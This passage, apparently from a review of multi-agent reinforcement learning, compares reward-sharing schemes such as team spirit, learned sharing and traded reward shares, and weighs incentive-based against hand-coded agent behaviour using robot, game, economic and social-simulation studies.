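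The targets did affect individual behaviour. In one mixed population for each game, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples in a patch unpicked, kept further away from each other and cleaned more of the river. They also went to clean while apples were still in view.

### Gradual sharing: team spirit

If sharing makes basic skills harder to learn, one remedy is to teach those skills first and increase sharing later. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a team of five agents that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the amount of sharing "team spirit". With team spirit τ, each agent receives

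r_i = (1 − τ) e_i + τ × (average reward of the whole team)

The average includes the agent's own reward, so the weight on that reward is 1 − τ + τ/n, where τ is team spirit and n is team size. For a team of five, this weight is 0.76 when team spirit is 0.3, 0.36 when it is 0.8, and 0.2, an equal split, when it is 1. Each team's reward is also reduced by what the opposing team earned, so agents share rewards with teammates and compete with the other team.

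Team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1.0 over OpenAI Five's ten months of training. In a later run, called Rerun, OpenAI kept it at 0.3 for the first 13 days and then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two. OpenAI planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun matched OpenAI Five's skill first. Five agents can therefore play at that level while each still weights its own reward nearly twice as heavily as it would under an equal split.

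That doesn't show that the gradual increase was necessary, because several other settings changed during both runs. Berner and colleagues describe Rerun's schedule as far from optimized.

Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues (2021) compared agents with and without team spirit in Megaverse, a fast simulator with eight three-dimensional tasks, such as exploring a maze, collecting objects and crossing an obstacle course. Teams of two or four agents trained either on individual reward or with a team spirit that rose from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps. Each result comes from three seeds.

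Team spirit helped only in the task where agents stack boxes into a tower. In the other tasks, it made no difference or lowered the score. Larger teams scored higher in the maze and object-collection tasks, but an agent can do well in both while ignoring its teammates, so sharing rewards only made it harder to tell which agent's actions had earned them.

In tower building, an agent earns 2^h for placing a box at height h. Under individual reward, two agents did about as well as one, and four did worse because they competed for the reward. This task also has a large gap between b and c. Suppose an agent could earn 8 by placing a box at height 3, but instead earns 2 by placing one at height 1, which gives its teammate a step up to height 5. If the teammate then earns 32 instead of 8, the agent gives up 6 and its teammate gains 24, so helping is worthwhile at any own-weight below 0.8.

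Petrenko and colleagues tested only a schedule that ends at full sharing. A schedule that stopped at a team spirit of 0.3 might have done less harm in the maze and still provided enough sharing for the tower.

### Learned sharing: weights that change with the situation

The own-weight can also be something that the agents learn. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, give each agent two policies, one that decides how to share and one that decides how to act. Each time step works as follows:

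1. The sharing policy looks at the agent's surroundings and decides what fraction of its reward to keep and what fraction to give each neighbour. The fractions add up to 1.
2. The acting policy sees what fractions the neighbours are offering and chooses an action.
3. The environment yields its rewards, and the agents divide them as promised.
4. Training adjusts the acting policy to increase the agent's own reward after sharing, and the sharing policy to increase the total for all agents.

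One test puts two agents in a corridor with a goal at each end and one in the middle. The middle goal is closer, but if both agents go for it, they collide and only one gets the reward of 1. Agents that didn't share rewards both went for the middle goal and averaged about 0.5. When agents learned how much to share, one began by giving its whole reward to the other. Neither then had an incentive to compete for the middle goal, and they soon earned close to the maximum of 1. Agents with fixed sharing weights also learned to cooperate, but more slowly.

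In a larger test called Jungle, 20 agents look for food. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating and 2 for attacking another agent, and the victim loses 4. In the last test, each agent controls the traffic lights at one intersection. The acting policy uses the same algorithm in every row of the next table.

| Sharing | Jungle: reward per step | Simulated grid: red lights per intersection | Shenzhen roads: red lights per intersection |
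|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.02 |
| Fixed | 0.71 | 0.80 | 1.94 |
| Learned | 0.86 | 0.58 | 1.71 |
| Estimated limit | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

(Higher is better in Jungle, and lower is better for traffic.)

Fixed sharing brought little or no benefit. A different fixed weight might have done better, but changes in the learned weights during the traffic test suggest that no single value would have suited the whole episode. Most agents kept less of their own reward during the two rush hours, and least during the second, when traffic was heaviest. This makes sense if a queue at one intersection does more damage to its neighbours when the roads are full, because b then rises relative to c.

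### Trading reward shares

The sharing policies of Yi and colleagues are meant to benefit the group, so they suit agents with a single owner. In *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, Kölle, Matheis and colleagues (2023) instead let each agent decide for its own benefit whether to share.

Kölle and colleagues let agents trade shares of their rewards, as in a stock market. Each agent starts with 100% of its own rewards, and two agents can swap equal fractions if both agree. They tested several versions of this method in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 2. The threshold is therefore 2/3, meaning that an agent gains from cooperating only if it keeps less than that share of its own rewards. The pair's total is −2 per round if both cooperate and −4 if both defect.

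| Rule | Total reward per round after training |
|---|---|
| Individual reward | −4 |
| Equal split, imposed | −2 |
| Each agent chooses in every round whether to split equally | −4 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 50% | −2 |
| Agents trade shares in blocks of 10% | −2 |

Letting agents choose each round whether to share failed because an agent could refuse to share in the same round in which it defected. Traded shares stay where they are until both agents agree to trade back, so neither can withdraw alone just before defecting. This probably explains why trading led to cooperation, although agents trading in 50% blocks learned slowly and defected for some time first. With 10% blocks, they settled on keeping about 40% of their own rewards, well below 67%, the most an agent can keep before defecting becomes the better choice.

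Kölle and colleagues also tried a two-agent version of Cleanup on a small map, where one agent starts in the river and the other near the apples. They compared four rules:

- Under individual reward, the agents earned very little and didn't learn to divide the work.
- With an equal split, the agent near the river became the cleaner and the other collected the apples.
- With trading before the episode, each agent proposed how much of its own reward to keep, in steps of 20%, and the higher of the two proposals applied to both. Proposals of 40% and 80%, for example, meant that each kept 80%. The agents divided the work, but their total reached only about 11, and it is unclear whether it would have stayed there.
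- With LIO, a method that Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, the agents learned to pay each other rewards. They also divided the work, though learning looked less steady than under the equal split.

The equal split is an important baseline, because it produced the same division of labour without a market. Trading has an advantage only if nobody can impose a split.

This version of Cleanup is an easy test of how much sharing is enough. The river is so far from the apples that the game will probably end before a cleaner that leaves the river can collect any. Cleaning therefore means giving up almost nothing, so c is close to zero and nearly any share in its partner's apples should be enough. In a version with three agents, one agent learned to clean when the agents could trade shares, while agents using LIO developed no clear strategy.

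### Who would agree to share?

A designer who owns all the agents can set the own-weight, but separate owners have to agree on it, and the transfers have to be worth something to them. If a firm's robot cleans the river all day and is rewarded only with a number in its training software, the firm gains nothing.

Trading shares gives each agent a part of everything its partner earns, while a payment rewards a particular action, such as cleaning the river. Payments can be more precise, but Willis and colleagues point out that agents would have to set one for every combination of actions in every situation, whereas they can agree on shares once, before play begins. In LIO, the recipient can't refuse a payment, which Kölle and colleagues consider a weakness.

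An agreement to share rewards also has to be binding, whether through a legal contract, a smart contract on a blockchain or a program that the other side can inspect. The reward must take a form that both sides value equally, such as money. Willis and colleagues give the example of fishing nations that exchange part of their profits, so that each loses something when another's fish stocks decline.

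In the prisoner's dilemma, both owners should be willing to sign an agreement, because each expects 1 without it and gets 3 with it. In other games, an owner may refuse because of what it expects the other to do. In Chicken, two players get 3 each if both give way and nothing if neither does. If only one gives way, it gets 1 and the other gets 4. An owner that is confident its rival will give way expects 4 without an agreement and 3 with it, so it won't sign. If both owners are this confident, neither gives way and both get nothing.

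Unequal stakes cause another problem. If all of A's rewards in the prisoner's dilemma are tripled, mutual cooperation yields 9 for A and 3 for B. For cooperation to remain worthwhile, each agent can now keep at most half of its own reward. B gives its other half to A. A needs to give B only 1/18 of its reward to secure B's cooperation. That leaves 4 units of A's other half, which A can't keep because it would then gain by defecting. If those go to B as well, both agents end up with 6, and A might object that it contributed most of the total.

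Willis and colleagues suggest handing the 4 units to a third party, which they call the lawyer. The lawyer divides them as the agents agreed beforehand, but gives units only to agents that cooperated. For instance, it could give 2 to each, leaving A with 8 and B with 4. A still gets more than B and has no reason to defect, since defecting would lose it the lawyer's 2 units.

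## Setting incentives compared with hand-coding behaviour

Nearly all the agents discussed so far learned their behaviour from a reward. In this approach, called incentive-based specification, the designer chooses the rewards and the agents learn what to do. A designer can also write the behaviour directly, as rules or a planning procedure, which gives the agents a hand-coded policy. Many systems combine the two approaches. For example, Balch's foraging robots learned when to use each of six behaviours he had written.

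Suppose robots A and B can each carry one item. An item is worth a reward of 10, and each step subtracts 1. Both robots target item X.

| | Steps to item X | Steps to item Y |
|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 2 | 3 |
| Robot B | 3 | 9 |

A designer might write the rule "yield to whoever is nearer". Robot A then takes X and nets 8, while robot B walks to Y and nets 1, for a total of 9. If A gave way instead, each robot would walk three steps and net 7, for a total of 14.

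Robots that learn from individual reward end up in the same places as under the rule, because A gets 8 at X and only 7 at Y. If they split all gains and losses equally, each gets 4.5 when A takes X and 7 when A yields, so A has a reason to yield even though it is nearer. Yielding lowers A's individual reward by 1 and raises B's by 6, so by the cooperation threshold from the previous section, A's weighted reward is higher when it yields at any own-weight below 6/7.

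A better rule is to choose the pairing with the fewest total steps, but the designer has to think of it. A designer who sets a reward instead doesn't need to know which robots should yield, but has to train them to see which ones do. We can compare the two approaches by how well the agents perform, how well they cope with change, how predictable they are and how much design work each approach takes.

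### Learning how long to wait

*Emergent Specialization in Swarm Systems* (Li, Martinoli and Abu-Mostafa, 2002) compared learning with an exhaustive search for the best hand-set behaviour. Simulated robots looked for sticks in a circular arena. Pulling out a stick took two robots, so a robot that found one gripped it and waited. If no help came within a set time, the robot let go and resumed searching.

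Each robot could learn only its waiting time. It changed the time slightly, checked whether performance improved, and then either continued in the same direction or reversed. It measured performance by its own rate of successful pulls under the local signal and by the team's rate under the global signal. Teams of two to six robots worked with four sticks. They had 1,600 simulated minutes to learn and another 1,600 for testing, and the researchers repeated each run 100 times.

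When all the robots in a team had to use the same waiting time, teams of five or six learned to match the best fixed setting. Smaller teams fell short by less than one standard deviation. When each robot could learn its own waiting time, most teams divided into patient and impatient robots and did better than the uniform teams, but slightly worse than the best combination found by search.

Specialising helps because two very patient robots can each grip a different stick and get stuck waiting for the other, whereas a patient robot and an impatient one will eventually meet at the same stick.

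The choice of reward signal made no significant difference. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each robot's success was closely aligned with the team's. Every successful pull counted for both robots, so a robot earned as much by waiting for a partner as by arriving to help. In Balch's task, by contrast, only one robot made each delivery, and global reward did worst.

Search therefore performed slightly better, but it took far more work. The researchers tried 33 waiting times for each robot in the mixed teams, which gives 561 combinations for two interchangeable robots and about 2.8 million for six. The search was feasible only because the simulation ran tens of thousands of times faster than real robots.

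The experiment tests hand-coding only narrowly, because both sides used the same hand-written program for searching and gripping. It provides good evidence that learning can tune one number in such a program, but little evidence about whether learning could replace the rest.

The robots in Kaminka and Douchan's foraging swarms learned more of their behaviour, and the swarms generally did best when robots responded to collisions differently from one another. A designer who gives every robot the same yielding rule excludes that solution.

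### Opponents the agents had not met

What an agent learns depends on the other players it trains with. Tampuu and colleagues (2017) compared two Pong agents, one trained against another learner and the other against the game's built-in program. Both received the ordinary competitive reward. The agent trained against the program was ahead at first because its opponent could already play, but after 50 epochs it lost to the agent trained against a learner by an average score of 21–2.

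The researchers then tested both agents against a hand-coded opponent that tries to keep its paddle level with the ball. They made four versions of it, which differ in how often it can choose a new action.

| Hand-coded opponent chooses an action every | Average result for the agent trained against a learner |
|---|---|
| Frame | Lost by 1.3 points |
| 2 frames | Won by 4.3 points |
| 3 frames | Won 21–2 |
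| 4 frames | Won 21–2 |

The agent trained against the built-in program lost to all four on average. It had learned to exploit an apparent weakness in that program, and that didn't help against other opponents. The last row is the fairest match because the trained agents chose an action every four frames. In that match, the agent trained against a learner won easily. But a one-sentence rule also beat a network trained for 12.5 million steps. As with the earlier Pong results, the averages don't cover repeated training runs.

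The foraging robots could have the same problem. A robot trained only with partners that gave way would have no incentive to learn to yield, and could get stuck the first time it met another robot that had not learned to yield.

Osoba, Vardavas and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Focused Agent-Based Modeling Using RL Behavioral Models*, found a similar weakness in the minority game, where every player chooses 0 or 1 each round and those in the smaller group win. In one experiment, the 300 ordinary players remembered the last two winning groups. Each had two randomly generated strategies, which listed a choice for every possible memory, and used whichever would have won more often so far.

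One learning player with a memory of three rounds joined them. The winning groups followed the repeating pattern 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and the learner soon predicted every round correctly. It needed all three rounds of memory because 1, 1 can be followed by either 1 or 0, whereas each run of three appears only once in the pattern, so only one number can follow it.

The learner often failed when the researchers moved it to a new population, even though the winning groups there also followed a simple pattern. The labels could be different, for instance. This is what happens if 0 and 1 swap places:

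| Last three winning groups | Next winner, original pattern | Next winner, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that had learned the middle column would be right half the time, no better than chance. Training the agent against a new population in every iteration helped only if it could also remember more rounds. According to Osoba and colleagues, it needs to remember six rounds to handle every population.

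The ordinary players kept switching between their two strategies as results came in. Hand-coded agents can adapt if the designer writes a procedure for it, but a learned policy stops adapting once training ends. In a smaller game with three learners among the ten players, training improved the learners' results, but the comparison with ordinary players was inconclusive.

### Learners and planners with the same problem

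Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that hand-coded agents which work well alone can fail together in ways nobody planned, a common worry about agents that learn their behaviour.

The experiments placed pairs of agents in two grid worlds. In one, the agents collected coins, and in the other, each had to pass through a single doorway to reach a target in the opposite room. Reaching a coin or target gave a reward of 50, and each step gave −1. One kind of agent learned from this reward, while the other used a hand-coded procedure to plan a short route. Each agent learned or planned without taking the other into account, as if they came from different manufacturers.

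In the coin task, one agent sometimes headed for a coin that the other agent was about to take, then followed that agent from coin to coin and collected nothing. In one example, one agent gathered all five coins in 20 steps while its partner followed. Both the learners and the planners had this problem in 15 of 20 random layouts. In the doorway task, the two agents reached the door at the same moment and blocked each other until the 30-step limit.

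The researchers had to fix each kind of agent separately. They changed the learners' distance measure so that a coin counted as further away if the other agent was on the path to it. For the planners, they increased the penalty for crossing some squares. Each change saved at least four steps on average in the coin task. In the doorway task, they sent one learner on a short detour so that it arrived later, and the pair finished in 13 steps. The planners, again with changed penalties, took 16.8 steps on average.

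In the coin task, the researchers hand-coded a fix for the learners that is close to "yield to whoever is nearer". That rule would not have helped at the doorway, where both agents were equally far away. A hand-coded rule for the doorway would need a tie-break, such as letting the robot with the lower serial number go first.

Altmann and colleagues give good evidence that written procedures can also lead to unplanned group failures. But we can't tell from their experiment whether learners can discover yielding for themselves, because each learner trained alone and never met an agent to yield to. Waiting two steps at the door reduces an agent's reward by 2 and makes it possible to earn 50, so even an agent rewarded individually has a reason to wait if the other won't.

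Neither approach was more predictable in every respect. After training, the learners always took the same route in the same situation, whereas the planners chose at random between equally good routes. But the learners were less predictable from one training run to the next, with one of ten runs failing to converge properly in the coin task and four of ten in the doorway task. The planners needed no training, and a designer could trace their deadlock to a route calculation that left out the other agent.

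### Firms that found three ways to make money

Economists also write rules for simulated agents. Brusatin, Padoan and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating the Economic Impact of Rationality through Reinforcement Learning and Agent-Based Modelling*, took an existing model of an economy and replaced some of its rule-following firms with learners. The model has 1,000 workers and 100 firms that sell consumer goods. In the original version, every such firm follows this rule:

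| | Price below the market average | Price at or above the market average |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm met or fell short of demand** | Raise the price | Produce more |
| **Firm has unsold goods** | Produce less | Cut the price |

Between 1 and 20 firms instead learned what price to charge and how much to produce. Like the others, they observed their price relative to the market and the gap between output and demand. Their reward was their profit, or −100 if they went bankrupt.

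The learners earned more than the rule-following firms, in three ways. When shoppers compared the prices of only two firms, a lone learner produced very little and charged very high prices. When shoppers compared five firms, it kept its price just below its rivals' and sold as much as it could. When three or more learners shared one table of estimated values, they produced moderate amounts and charged roughly the market price.

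Under the written rule, a firm already at the market average never raises its price, so the rule could hardly have led a firm to the first strategy. This is perhaps the best example of what learning can add, since the rule's author had no need to consider that a firm might want to sell less.

A designer who knew only the reward would also have struggled to predict which strategy the learners would choose. The choice depended on how many prices shoppers compared, how many firms were learning, and how the firms learned. When each learner kept its own table of values instead of sharing one, a group of three continued to undercut the market, but a group of 20 split between all three strategies and earned higher total profits than learners with a shared table.

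The economy's total output rose with any number of learning firms. But undercutting by the learners made rule-following firms more likely to go bankrupt, and output then fluctuated more than in the original model. It fluctuated less than in the original when the learners charged the market price. At least 80 of the 100 firms still followed a fixed rule that the learners could exploit, so these results may not hold if every firm learns.

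### How much work does a reward save?

Brusatin and colleagues argue that choosing a sensible reward is easier than programming detailed rules. Bradley (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning for Qualitative Group Behaviours Applied to Non-player Computer Game Characters*, makes a similar case for computer games, where designers usually script the computer-controlled characters. Scripting time grows at least in proportion to the number of different characters, so many characters end up behaving the same way.

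Bradley wanted to use rewards to specify relationships within a group of characters. To make characters perform equally well, for instance, he subtracted the standard deviation of their scores from the reward. This penalty is 2 for our two collectors with 6 and 2 items, and 0 for two collectors with 4 each. It is also 0 if each collects only one item, so the designer still needs to reward collecting. Bradley found that characters could learn to perform more equally, though their overall performance fell somewhat, and that results got worse as he added characters and groups.

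He also acknowledges that designers lose some fine control over the characters and have to invest in a technology not yet proven in commercial games. A script may be tedious to write, but the designer can change one line without retraining any agents. With a reward, much of the work moves to choosing what the agents observe, setting up the learning algorithm and testing the result. Rewards probably save the most work when a designer needs many different behaviours and doesn't much mind what each one looks like.

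### What would a new rule provoke?

The strongest reason to use incentives in a model of a society or a market is that the modeller doesn't need to know the agents' behaviour in advance. Osoba and colleagues propose that a modeller specify only what an agent can observe, what it can do and what it values. The modeller can then change a rule and see how the agents respond.

Suppose the warehouse introduces a penalty of 3 for using its central aisle. Robots with the yielding rule carry on as before, because the rule doesn't take the penalty into account. Robots that learn may take another route, wait until several items are ready, or find a loophole in how the penalty is applied. *Artificial Utopia* (Oswald, 2025) proposes using similar simulations to test new democratic institutions, such as citizens' assemblies and worker-run firms, with less risk than trying them on people.

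Sert, Bar-Yam and Morales (2019), in *Segregation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning and Agent Based Modeling*, set rewards for two types of agents on a grid. An agent gained 1 for every agent of its own type that came into view and lost 1 for every agent of the other type. The researchers then added a reward of 0, 25, 50 or 75 for hunting the other type. As this reward rose, the two types became less segregated. Younger agents did more of the hunting, while older ones stayed among their own type.

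The rules did not specify this division by age. The researchers looked for it in US census data and found that more segregated areas tended to have older residents, with a correlation of 0.4. This is an interesting lead, but many things besides the model's mechanism could produce such a correlation. The agents became less segregated because they were killing each other, and a policymaker who looked only at the segregation score might have called that a success.

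This is a general problem with rewards and targets. The Pong agents that avoided losing the ball by never serving it are another case. A hand-coded agent can also fail by following its instructions, as when two robots that yield to whichever is nearer meet at equal distances, but the designer can find and read the faulty instruction. With learning agents, the designer may have to change the reward and retrain, preferably with several seeds, to see whether the behaviour goes away.

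### Good learners can be poor models of people

In a simulation of society, an agent that earns more reward isn't necessarily more realistic. Osoba and colleagues also put learners into a model of influenza with a simulated population of about ten thousand, based on Portland, Oregon. The ordinary agents based their vaccination decisions on their own past experience and that of people they knew. The researchers had used surveys to estimate how strongly such experience affects real decisions.

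A learning agent received a reward for each season in which it avoided flu. After training, it avoided flu a couple of percentage points more often over 100 seasons than the ordinary agents, which followed a rule based on survey answers. But the reward didn't account for the vaccine's cost or inconvenience, or for worry about it. If the vaccine offers any protection, the best policy under this reward is to get it every year, which many people don't do. The learner therefore probably became less like the people surveyed.

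Osoba and colleagues say that learners would be representative if the modeller knew what real people value and could express it as a reward. A modeller could add the cost of a vaccination, limit the agent's memory or stop its training early, but each change brings back some of the guesswork that learning was meant to remove. Oswald also counts the difficulty of representing human thinking among the persistent limits of simulation.

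A rule fitted to data seems better for predicting next winter's vaccinations if little else changes. Agents that learn from rewards are more useful for exploring how people might exploit a new subsidy, as long as the modeller treats the result as a possibility to check.

### Searching for the reward

If it is hard to predict what behaviour a reward will produce, a designer can try many rewards and keep those that work. Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, did this for a single learner playing Pong against the game's built-in opponent. They divided the screen into three areas: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the learner's paddle. Each reward signal assigned 0 or 1 to each area, giving 2³ = 8 possible signals. At each time step, the learner received the value assigned to the area where the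 ball was.

The search had three goals: to score as many points as possible, to concede as many as possible, and to "cooperate" by making each point last. It began with three random signals and trained a separate network on each. After every million steps, it tested the networks, dropped the worst signal for each goal and added new ones, until each goal had one signal left.

The table shows results after 8 million training steps for the three winning signals, one close competitor and two rewards that the researchers wrote by hand.

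| When the learner receives 1 | Points scored | Points conceded | Steps per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball is behind the opponent (chosen for winning) | 494 | 499 | 100 |
| Never (chosen for losing) | 0 | 1,382 | 72 |
| Ball is in play or behind the opponent (chosen for cooperating) | 194 | 200 | 253 |
| Ball is in play | 48 | 503 | 181 |
| Hand-written: learner scores a point | 528 | 289 | 122 |
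| Hand-written: neither player scores | 140 | 331 | 212 |

The best way to make an agent lose was to give it no reward, so that it learned nothing. The reward signal chosen for cooperation is more surprising, because it also rewards the agent for ending a rally by scoring. Muszyński and colleagues doubt that a person would have chosen it.

The learner receives 1 at every step except when the ball is behind its own paddle, which amounts to a constant reward minus a penalty for missing. Penalising misses is a sensible way to encourage long rallies, and a player that avoids missing will also win points when its opponent makes a mistake. This signal ranked second of the eight for scoring.

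The results for winning show that a search still depends on the goal the designer sets. The goal counted only points scored, so the search chose a learner that conceded slightly more points than it won. In this test, the obvious hand-written reward scored more and conceded less. After another million steps, the reward chosen by the search scored more than the hand-written one, 505 points to 482, but still conceded more, 385 to 289. The order also changed for cooperation, where a reward for keeping the ball in play moved slightly ahead, at 229 steps per point to 223. The researchers note that it isn't obvious when training should stop.

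Eight signals are few enough to try them all. With ten areas and three reward levels, there would be 3¹⁰ = 59,049 signals, each needing millions of training steps.

Other methods adjust the reward while the agents learn. In *Emergent Coordination through Competition* (2019), agents playing a ball game received several small rewards as well as one for the result of the match. The method trained a population of agents and used match results to adjust the weight of each reward. The weight shifted from quick individual rewards towards the result of the game, and the agents went from chasing the ball to playing more as a team. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) combined learning with a form of natural selection, and agents in social dilemmas developed a disposition to cooperate that nobody had programmed.

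Agents are more willing to cooperate with partners who have a good reputation, but designers have typically written the norm that determines who deserves one. In *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ren, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the agents learn how to judge each other, and the resulting reputations shape the agents' rewards. In a warehouse, the designer would no longer specify which robots should yield or which ones deserve a bad reputation. The robots would have to agree on those norms among themselves, and the designer would have to check whether the norms get the items delivered.
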